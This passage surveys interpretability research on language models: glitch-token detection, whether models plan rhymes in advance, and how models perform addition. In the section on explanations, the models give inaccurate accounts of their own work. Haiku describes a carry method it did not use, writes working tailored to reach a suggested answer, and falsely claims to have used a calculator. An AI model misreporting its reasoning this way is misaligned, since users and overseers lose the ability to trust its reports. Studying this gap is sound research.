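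A commenter pointed to a deeper problem. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning it uses the same weights to read a token and to score it as an output. The commenter believed that GPT-3 keeps the two sets separate. Output weights change at every training step, even for tokens that never appear, because the model has to learn not to predict them. The odd positions of these tokens in GPT-2 may therefore show that the model has learned never to output them, rather than that it has learned nothing about them. The geometric argument also concerns output weights, so it would not apply to the input embeddings of a model like GPT-J, which keeps input and output weights separate.

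The commenter seems to be right on this point, because the best way to find these tokens depends on whether a model's embeddings are tied. An unusual position was a useful clue, but there was no single position to look for.

### Turning the discovery into a method

Land and Bartolo call these tokens under-trained and use a different indicator for each design. For a model with separate input and output weights, they use the length of the input embedding:

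length of e = √(e₁² + e₂² + … )

An embedding with a small norm suggests that its token rarely or never appeared in training. Rumbelow and Watkins had tested this idea and rejected it, but they apparently used a small version of GPT-2, which has tied embeddings.

For tied models, they start with tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders that developers add to the vocabulary. Training pushes the output weights of all unused tokens in roughly the same direction, so the researchers average the known ones to get a reference u. They then calculate each token's cosine distance from it, using the same measure of similarity that CLIP uses to compare a picture with a caption:

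distance of token i = 1 − (similarity between eᵢ and u)

A token that points in exactly the same direction as the reference has a distance of 0, and tokens with smaller distances are more suspicious.

Land and Bartolo take the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and test each token with prompts. They leave out tokens that ordinary text can't produce and those that stand for only part of a character.

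The test of " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J shows how this works. Because GPT-J has separate input and output embeddings, the researchers ranked its tokens by the length of their input embeddings. This gave 999 candidates, including " SolidGoldMagikarp". A program then tested the string with three prompts. The first describes a device that copies its input, shows about twenty identical examples and stops where the next copy should appear. The second has an assistant explain what a phrase means, in a format where each answer begins by repeating the phrase. The third is the string repeated many times. GPT-J generated three tokens after each prompt, and the program recorded the highest probability that " SolidGoldMagikarp" received at any point. That probability is high for a normal token. For " SolidGoldMagikarp", it was below 1%, the threshold for confirming a failure.

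The same string is not among the confirmed failures for GPT-2, although the two models share a vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 failing tokens in GPT-J and 67 in GPT-2 XL. They think GPT-J has more because its training text was less like the text used to build the tokenizer.

The researchers tested 47,279 candidates across 24 models and confirmed 11,210, or 24%, counting a string once for each model in which it failed. Rates ranged from 6 of 1,280 in Jamba to 2,450 of 2,966 in one version of Qwen1.5. The Qwen and Gemma models account for three-quarters of the confirmed failures. In the other models, the rate was about 9%.

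These rates don't show how many failures the 2% cut-off missed, so Land and Bartolo checked this with OLMo, a model whose training data is public. They ran the prompting test on all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191 failures. The 993 candidates chosen from the weights included 175 of these, so testing only the candidates would have found 92% of the failures with a fiftieth of the testing. Exhaustive testing would have found them all, so the internal method mainly saved effort. OLMo also gave the best evidence for the mechanism, because the indicators closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training.

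The method needs a model's weights, but its results can carry over to closed models that share a tokenizer. Land and Bartolo took suspicious tokens from open models and asked OpenAI's models to reformat a list of passwords containing those tokens without changing the passwords. All the models older than GPT-4o got many wrong. For Claude 2.1, they had only the tokenizer, so they looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones. Some of these caused failures, but none seemed to affect Claude 3.

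Later detection tools look at more of the model. According to *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), GlitchHunter groups suspicious embeddings, GlitchProber uses attention patterns and activations from the middle layers, and GlitchMiner searches for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about its next word.

### Failures in models of 2025 and 2026

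The first search for anomalous tokens in DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, and R1, the reasoning model built on it, used only prompts. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) describes how its author cut the vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to 70,698, mostly by removing Chinese and broken characters, and asked DeepSeek-V3 to repeat each remaining token twice. The model turned " Nameeee" into emojis, arrows and other symbols. R1 sometimes treated it as the marker that ends its private reasoning, and its output became confused. Many other failures involved words in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. DeepSeek's weights were public, but the author left studying the embeddings for later. The whole catalogue took about a day, which shows how easy such failures are to find once someone knows they exist.

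The search for failures in GPT-5 began with the weights of GPT-oss, an open model that OpenAI had released with the same vocabulary. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) measured the length of every embedding in GPT-oss. About 936 tokens had very short embeddings, but these were reserved tokens and unused bytes. The more interesting strings had unusually long embeddings, the opposite of what Land and Bartolo's indicator would suggest. Many were Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. Finke asked several models to translate about 50 of these phrases. GPT-5 failed on all four attempts for about 20 of them, while Claude 4, the comparison model, always answered correctly. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word for "people".

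In *GlitchPatch*, the broadest recent survey and also a behavioural one, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to repeat, spell and count the characters in every token in their vocabularies. The share of tokens that failed at least one task ranged from 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% in the older Mistral-7B. Land and Bartolo's figure was typically 0.1–1%, but the difference doesn't mean that the problem has grown, because these tests also count a token as a failure if a model has seen it many times but miscounts its letters.

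Tang and colleagues also repaired an average of 85.10% of the failures without changing the models' weights, by replacing each faulty token with a sequence of other tokens that spells the same text. They chose the sequence that worked best in trials. The result suggests that the models can usually handle the text and that the problem comes from the single token that represents it. The fault can also affect ordinary requests. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts, but with a space after "fort" it correctly described a library of icons.

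They say, based on user reports, that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The GPT-6 report is a complaint about endless repetition. The Opus 5 report seems to concern a different problem. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Hruss (2026) found that the words "see the below" followed by a dash produced very strange replies. These are common words, and Hruss thinks the model was filling in what looked like an unfinished prompt.

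## Does a language model choose its rhyme before it writes the line?

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line had to make sense and rhyme with the first. A model could write such a line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could pick a likely last word at the start and write a line that leads up to it.

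Language models learn to predict one token at a time, so the researchers expected the model to improvise, choosing its rhyme only at the end of the line. They thought features for the rhyme and features for the meaning would together make "rabbit" more likely at that point.

To check, researchers computed an attribution graph for the word "rabbit" and traced the influences backwards. Many of the important features were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. At that position, features for the closing sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features then promoted "rabbit" as the last word.

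The researchers' "planned-word features" also respond to words outside poetry. One that they took from another poem responds to the word "green" in all sorts of text, even when it is misspelled.

### What happened when the researchers changed the word

If the "rabbit" features at the line break help determine the last word, suppressing them should change that word. With them suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which ends with the other candidate.

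The researchers then tested whether it mattered where in the text they intervened. At one token after another, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features, added "green", and measured how likely the line was to end in a different word. The intervention had an effect only at the line break. If the "green" feature just made the model more likely to say "green" next, it should have worked best near the end of the line, not several words earlier. But Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the study doesn't report how strong the steering was, and stronger steering later in the line might also have worked.

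To test whether the planned last word also influenced the rest of the line, the researchers made another graph, for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features appeared in it and promoted features for comparisons, which tend to be active before phrases such as "like a". A comparison gives the line a way to end with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced the comparison with "a powerful", which suits the ending "habit". They also let the model rewrite the whole line 500 times in each experiment, and it changed the line's structure to fit the new ending.

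These results come from one couplet, so the researchers also tested injecting "rabbit" or "green" on a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the unaltered model wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme.

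This shows that a word placed at the line break can control the line, but it doesn't show how often the model puts one there itself. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggested that their transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words in the other poems, or that the model may not always plan. The 70% figure doesn't help decide between these explanations, because the injection supplies a word whether or not the model had already planned one.

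People already knew that Haiku could rhyme, so the study revealed a new mechanism rather than a new behaviour. Intervention tests support this mechanism, and the line about the green meadow was induced by one of these interventions.

### How much does the word "planning" claim?

The Haiku experiments support a more modest sense of "planning" than comparing alternatives and working out a series of steps. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which shares an author with the Haiku study, counts a model as planning only if it plans both forward and backward. A model plans forward if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to write something that prepares for the word.

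The paper's example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already have features for "Austin" active when it reads "Texas", and removing them may stop it from naming the city. That would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" with or without those features, so there is no backward planning.

Someone could accept the Haiku results and still think "planning" is the wrong word for them. On a more sceptical reading, the "rabbit" features only make "rabbit" more likely. Because later steps can use these features, words that go well with rabbits also become more likely, and by the end of the line "rabbit" is the obvious choice without any part of the model having worked backwards from the ending.

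Two details fit this reading. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, so the model had apparently not settled on either. And one line that the researchers present as a successful injection of "rabbit" ends with "like a timid hare", so there the feature seems to have supplied a subject more than an exact word.

The sceptical reading is less able to explain where the words appear. A feature that only made a mention of rabbits more likely could produce one anywhere in the line, but in most cases the injected word came at the end. The sceptical reading also doesn't easily explain why the "rabbit" features promoted "like", a word with no special connection to rabbits.

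Still, the two readings are more similar than they sound. A nudge at the line break that reliably produces a line leading up to a particular word meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, even if the model does nothing resembling deliberation. The most important question is whether the middle of the line changes to suit the ending.

### Looking for the same thing in open models

Outsiders can't repeat the Haiku experiments because Anthropic has kept the model and its transcoder private. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *What's the plan?* and add that the original evidence consists of a few persuasive examples. Several groups have looked for planned rhymes in models with public weights.

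In one of the earliest attempts, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot prompt to Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as part of a plan only if it pointed to a specific later word and if suppressing it early changed the next word, changed at least one word between it and the later word, and made the later word disappear.

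No group of features passed. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where they seemed to combine with features for sounds and features for compulsion, which "had to grab" had activated. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Haiku.

The same small model that improvised its rhymes did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. A feature was already promoting the "1" that selects this element several tokens before the model wrote it. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed its test.

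Maar and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights and described planning as universal. For each of ten rhymes they collected 85 first lines and averaged the model's activations at a single token. They then calculated

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

and added it at that token on fresh lines. When they did this at the last word of the first line, all 23 models could be pushed towards the new rhyme. In all but the weakest rhymers, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

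This result alone is weak evidence of planning. The last word of the first line determines the rhyme, so changing the activations there is much like changing the word. A model that didn't plan ahead would also respond to the change, as long as it used information from the first line when it produced the rhyme. The line break is a better place to test because it contains no word to rhyme with. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

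### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions more closely in *Where's the Plan?*, using 14 models with up to 70 billion weights. They first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the rhyming word from the activations at one token. In the larger models, the probes worked well at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote the rhyme. In ordinary prose, similar probes did no better at that distance than guesses based on word frequency.

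A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so this may not be a plan. The activations at the line break may simply contain information about the word before it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its later outputs from its activations, although the task requires no planning.

Ma and Rui therefore used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They chose pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". If the activations at a token determine the rhyme, copying them from the "fear" run into the "fright" run should make the second run rhyme with "fear". The table gives the percentage of lines that switched to the new rhyme when the researchers copied the activations at every layer. It shows the smallest model, a middle-sized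 one and the largest in each family.

| Model | Copied at the last word (%) | Copied at the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama 3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Each figure comes from 100 lines but only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is too large for that to matter. In Gemma 3 27B, copying activations at the last word stops working at around layer 30, just as copying them at the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads. Changing only what those heads passed from the last word to the line break had 90% of the effect of replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer.

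The other models that rhyme have to retrieve the sound from the first line when they produce the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen worked out how this happens in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. As the model nears the end of its second line, features that signal the end of a line of verse become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and bring the rhyme sound forward, which makes words with that sound more likely.

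Even the result for Gemma 3 27B is narrower than the claim about Haiku. The features in Haiku stood for particular words, whereas Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success. A model can represent the rhyme sound at the line break without having chosen a word, because the first line has already set that sound.

### Does the rest of the line prepare for the rhyme?

Evidence of backward planning is more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen looked for it in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. At the end of the first line, they turned down the features for its rhyme and turned up those for a different one. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of couplets. Without steering, the 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, so the steering worked fairly well. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning.

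The researchers then removed the last word from both the steered lines and the original lines, and had the models fill it in while still steering them towards the new rhyme. If the models had written the steered lines to lead up to the new rhyme, they should have produced it more often in those lines than in the originals. They produced it about equally often in both, so there was no sign of strong backward planning.

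Maar and colleagues used a test that doesn't require altering the model. They took second lines that a model had written, deleted the last word, hid the first line and asked the model to finish what was left. For example, one model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" after a line ending in "brick". All 23 models supplied a word that rhymed with the hidden line more often than chance, even though they had no reason to look for a rhyme without seeing that line.

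Subject matter could explain part of this, since a line about darkness may lead to "night" whether or not anything has to rhyme. The steered test partly answers that objection, because lines the models wrote under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one, even though the first line still had its old subject. Anyone could have run the unsteered test on a model's ordinary output, without looking inside the model. It would have hinted at backward planning but not shown where the model stored the rhyme.

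The two sets of results conflict less if the models prepare for a rhyme only a few words ahead. When Maar and colleagues steered the line about enduring every trick towards an "-ain" rhyme, Gemma 2 9B favoured the ending "sun and rain", but the beginning of the line stayed the same. In a minority of Qwen3 14B's couplets, Hanna and Ameisen also found features for a specific rhyming word that were active shortly before it, such as a "night" feature before the phrase "in the night". Setting up a phrase like that takes much less planning than composing a whole line around its last word.

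The clearest planning in Qwen3 models involves choosing one word to fit the next. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an" if the word after that will be "accountant". The 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Removing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and boosting them where a model had failed to choose "an" made "an" more likely. Smaller models could work out how many dogs remained when four out of five left, but then wrote "there are 1 dog".

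### A closer attempt to repeat the Haiku test

Jacopin tried to reproduce the position test on four models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion weights, using several publicly available transcoders. As in Haiku, steering worked at only one position, but here it was the last token before the rhyme, or in one case the token before that. Steering at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. Random features also had their largest effect at the end of the prompt, though that effect was much smaller. A single effective position is therefore not by itself a sign of planning, and Haiku's result is interesting because its effective position came so early.

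Those prompts stopped just before the rhyme, which left the models little to plan. So Jacopin also steered at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In one version of the experiment with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, whereas Haiku had usually put its injected word at the end. A typical Gemma line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which opens with the injected word and keeps the original rhyme.

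The difference may come partly from how the features were chosen. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for these models and chose features by the words they directly promote, which may favour features that make a model output a word immediately. The choice can greatly change the effect. In one Qwen3 model, replacing a single injected feature raised the target word's probability from 3.5 times its starting value to 33,860 times, though it was still below 1%.

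In a further test that did not use features, Jacopin gave Gemma 2 2B pairs of poems that were identical up to the word that set the rhyme, and copied all the activations at the line break from one poem to the other. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 when nothing was copied, a difference that could easily be chance. The activations at the line break differed between the poems, so they carried some information about the word, but the model did not use it to choose the rhyme.

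Jacopin presents this as a limit on where the Haiku result holds, not a refutation. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the small models improvise. The current version describes improvisation as the simplest explanation but not a finding, because failing to find a plan does not prove there isn't one.

Size probably explains some of the difference between these models and Haiku, but not all of it, because steering at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B, while the larger Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B don't use the rhyme information there. Ma and Rui leave open why Gemma differs. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan, because the earlier words they are given are always correct, even where the models would have written the wrong ones. They suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, because a model has to continue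 from its own mistakes.

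## Does a language model add numbers the way it says it does?

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers without writing out the steps. Addition is easier to study than rhyme because the numbers from 0 to 99 form only 10,000 pairs, so researchers can try them all and see exactly which ones activate a feature. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model gets from 36 + 59 to 95, then asked it how it had done the sum, and its explanation didn't match the method they had traced.

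### Two routes to 95

Most people learn at school to add the ones first. For 36 + 59, they add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down 5 and carry 1, then add the tens, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The order matters because they can't finish the tens without knowing the carry.

The attribution graph for this sum shows two parallel routes. One uses rough sizes. A feature for adding a number near 57 feeds a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that particular pair, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate can be rough because any value between 90 and 100 would lead to the same answer.

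The researchers call the features for pairs "lookup table" features, because the model seems to have memorised the table of one-digit sums, as many people do. It needs this intermediate step because a feature that reads the two numbers separately can't recognise their sum. Such a feature adds up a contribution from each number and becomes active if the total is above zero. It follows that

total(1 + 4) + total(2 + 3) = total(1 + 3) + total(2 + 4)

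because both sides contain the same contributions. A feature for sums of 5 would need positive totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. At least one total on the right would then be positive too, and the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6.

To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums through the model and recorded the feature's activity at the equals sign. They drew the results as a square grid called an operand plot, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, because the sum stays the same along a diagonal. The 6-plus-9 feature appears as a regular pattern of dots, ten apart. In 200 of the sums, one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, while 1,000 sums have a total ending in 5, so the two kinds of feature are easy to tell apart on the plot. When the researchers had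 only passages of ordinary text, they mistook a 6-plus-9 feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5.

The researchers then suppressed features in Haiku to check the graph. Suppressing the last-digit features for either number weakened the last-digit route but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. In the school method, losing a digit from the ones column would also make the carry uncertain. Without the feature for 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself. Without the feature for 9, the same pattern would have given 92, but the model answered 91.

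### The model's explanation

The researchers asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They made a graph for this conversation too, and found that the answer came from the same set of features as before, so the new wording had not made the model switch to the method it described.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch comes from training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through weight changes that make its answers more accurate. It can therefore learn both without its explanations describing how it adds.

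A single short exchange can't show how often this happens. The model may also have interpreted "How did you get that?" as a request for a method that works. A person who saw at a glance that the answer was 95 might still explain it in columns. The reply gives a correct way to check the sum, but it doesn't describe well what the model did. The order of the questions also matters, because a one-word answer left the model no room to write out its working. If it had written out the columns first, it could have used those digits, and the same description might have been accurate.

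The graph is also incomplete, so it can't rule out a carry in the parts nobody can interpret. The suppression test makes that less likely, because the model still produced the estimate when the ones digits were disturbed.

A second example gives better evidence that written working can misrepresent a calculation, because the researchers could check it with ordinary prompts. They gave the model a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't compute this cosine directly. According to the graph, it worked backwards from the 4 and the 5 to a cosine of 0.8, then presented that value as a step towards the answer. If this is right, a different hint should produce different working. The researchers changed the suggested answer several times, and each time the model wrote working that led to the new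 one. In a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, the hint did not change its final answer.

The researchers had a clear guess about what they would find in these examples, which they call somewhat artificial. When they gave the model the cosine problem without a hint, it claimed to have used a calculator. They could tell this was false without a graph, because the model had no calculator.

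### How well do explanations match internals in general?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Researchers can't observe the reasoning directly, so they use indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

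Many of these substitutes involve only the model's behaviour. For example, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) counts an explanation as faithful if it is consistent with what the model does, because there is no known true explanation to compare it with. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict how a model would answer related questions, with and without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Some explanations were still very misleading. One model's decision about whether to swerve contradicted its explanation once the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

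Haiku's explanation of carrying the one would probably do very well on this kind of test. Anyone who used the school method to predict the model's answers to other sums would be right whenever the model added correctly. A behavioural test can therefore show that an explanation is useful without showing that it describes the calculation. Such an explanation may be enough for most purposes, but it would not help someone predict when the calculation will fail.

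*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical and argues that language models have no access to the processes that produce their outputs. It also considers the existing tests unsuitable, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations for the same prompt. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests for this access by training models to describe their own internal representations and mechanisms, then checking whether a model describes itself better than an explainer built from another model does. This is closer to the comparison the addition example needs, though it is a different task from noticing when researchers have altered a model's activations. Researchers would have to compare Haiku's explanations with its internals over many sums to find out how often it misdescribes its addition.

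### The same feature in tables and citations

An operand plot completely describes a feature's activity, but only on sums written in one form. Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for the 6-plus-9 feature and found it active in passages that didn't look like arithmetic.

The feature was active in a badly scanned table of astronomical measurements, at the point where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation ended. The observation started at 6 minutes past the hour, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The correct minute was 45, which is 6 plus 39. The feature was also active in a table of business costs that rose by about $9,000 a row. There, $35,820 followed $26,880, and in thousands, 26 plus 9 is 35.

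The researchers studied a third example, a citation, in more detail. It gave the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, page 837, followed by the year 1995. The journal published its first volume in 1960 and then one a year, so

year of publication = (founding year − 1) + volume number = 1959 + 36 = 1995

The 6 comes from the volume number and the 9 from a year that doesn't appear in the citation. The attribution graph contained five features that the researchers recognised from their graphs of plain sums. These combined with two groups of features about the journal, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for those founded in years ending in 0. The model again seemed to combine a rough size with a last digit.

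But the model could also have memorised that volume 36 of *Polymer* came out in 1995. To test whether it was adding, the researchers replaced the 6-plus-9 feature with a 9-plus-9 feature. The prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which has the last digit they expected because 9 plus 9 is 18. If the model had memorised the date, there would be no reason to expect 1998 in particular. Suppressing the 6-plus-9 feature also changed the prediction, mostly through its effect on later features.

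The researchers knew that Haiku could add plain sums before they set out to learn how, but they noticed the feature's activity in these passages before they knew that the model was adding there. The result is still a new mechanism more than a new behaviour, because supplying the right year for a citation is ordinary for a language model. A test on natural inputs could have gone further, for instance by asking for the years of rarely cited volumes, which the model is less likely to have memorised.

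The two tables are weaker evidence, because the researchers described the feature's activity there but reported no interventions. They also wrote that there is "often" a reason to expect a 5 where the feature is active, but didn't count the exceptions. They don't know how the model detects that a citation requires addition, or how it selects which numbers to add.

The same features can also supply a step in a longer calculation. When the model completed "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering 9. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, led it to multiply the 9 by 3 instead.

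### Is it a bag of rules or a single method?

Two teams that studied arithmetic in models with public weights disagree about what to call the method they found. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make the right answer slightly more likely. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe an algorithm. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

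Nikankin and colleagues first used activation patching to find the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic. These were a few attention heads, which copy information about the numbers to the last position, and the MLPs. In Llama 3 8B, their main example, these parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance when the researchers replaced all other activations with averages. Within the middle and later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough.

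The researchers then plotted when each of these neurons was active. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, along with those of many wrong ones. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. The researchers listed rules like these and counted a neuron as following a rule if the problems that activated it most strongly overlapped enough with the problems the rule covers. By this measure, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. The researchers wrote the list after looking at the neurons, so the 91% partly reflects how well they chose the rules.

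Removing neurons gave stronger evidence. When the team removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums that rule covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other sums. The model still got most of the covered sums right because several rules support each answer. Removing neurons from several relevant rules at once reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number from irrelevant rules.

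Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how a model represents a single number. They ran the numbers from 0 to 360 through GPT-J and looked for regular patterns in its activations. One pattern rises steadily as the numbers get larger, and others repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They added a pattern that repeats every 100 and modelled the activations for a number a as a weighted combination of nine values:

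a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair of cosine and sine values gives a position on a circle. On the circle for T = 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 36 have the same position. A circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

Adding two numbers then means adding two turns, as on a clock face. On the circle for T = 10, 36 is six-tenths of a turn and 59 is nine-tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, ending at the position for 5. On the circle for T = 100, 36 and 59 together make 95 hundredths of a turn.

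To test the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, patched in activations for the right one, and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. They compared patches made from the model's real activations, from the helix, and from a general-purpose summary of the activations that, like the helix, uses nine values.

| Task | Real activations | Helix | General summary |
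|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix did better than the general summary and nearly as well as the real activations. It did worse than the summary on the last three tasks, so it probably leaves out something about how the model represents numbers. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not reproduce the result for addition, which suggests that the formula can't fit just any arrangement of numbers.

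In GPT-J, a few attention heads bring both helices to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert this into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how the MLPs perform the central step. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

but they were unable to isolate this calculation.

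The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues would say that a neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a rule. Because its activity repeats every ten numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark can also describe it as responding to a position on a circle. When they replaced the inputs of the important neurons with values from their formula, the model kept about 75% of its performance, so some neurons may not fit this description. Anthropic's researchers found some features in Haiku that don't fit it, including features for sums that begin with a particular digit.

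The disagreement is mostly about whether the neurons carry out one procedure when they combine the two numbers, and nobody has worked out that step. There is strong evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix, but it doesn't settle this question, because a collection of separate rules could also take its inputs from a helix.

Haiku's two routes also have a precedent in open models. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) attributes the rough size of an answer mainly to MLPs, and properties such as whether it is even mainly to attention layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs did most of the computation in GPT-J, so the split between MLPs and attention may vary between models. All these accounts may need changes for models such as Gemma 2 9B, which read numbers one digit at a time.

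### Which sums should go wrong?

If Haiku uses the two routes in the graph, its mistakes should follow a pattern. An estimate that is wrong by more than 5 would produce an answer that is off by 10 but has the correct last digit. A mistake in the last-digit route would produce an answer that is about the right size but has the wrong last digit.

Forgetting to carry in the school method also gives an answer that is wrong by 10, in this case 85. Sums with nothing to carry, such as 42 + 36, would distinguish the two methods, because a poor estimate could still make the answer 10 too high or too low.

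The helix account also predicts errors of 10, since a model could read the circle for T = 10 correctly but get the size of the answer wrong. Errors of 10 would therefore be evidence against the school method, but they would not distinguish Haiku's two routes from a helix. A model using a bag of heuristics would probably make less regular mistakes, concentrated on sums where the relevant rules happen to give the right answer too little support.

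GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B make many mistakes that researchers could study. They got only 80.5% and 77.2% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's 10,000 sums right, compared with 98.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. But in the patching experiments behind their main results, both teams used only sums that the models had got right, so those experiments provide little evidence about errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark do argue that knowing a model's algorithm can help explain its mistakes. Haiku's wrong answers of 98 and 91 don't test the predictions either, because the researchers caused them by suppressing features.

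Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 arithmetic prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong, to see what might explain the mistakes. On average, more neurons were relevant to the wrong answers, whereas fewer would be expected if the model had too few rules for some sums. The rules' total contribution to the right answer's score was lower for the sums the model got wrong, as expected if they gave that answer too little support, but the difference was small. The researchers already knew which answers were wrong when they made this comparison. To make a prediction, they would have to use the neurons' contributions to pick out sums that the model is likely to get wrong before looking at its answers.

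## Can knowing a mechanism tell you which input will break it?

Researchers can try to predict a model's mistakes from the circuit behind a behaviour, which is the small set of the model's parts that produces it. They work out what kind of input the circuit should handle badly, then test the unaltered model on such inputs. The pictures that misled CLIP came from a similar idea. Two teams tried something like this with GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, and a third tried it with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

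### Sentences that repeat both names

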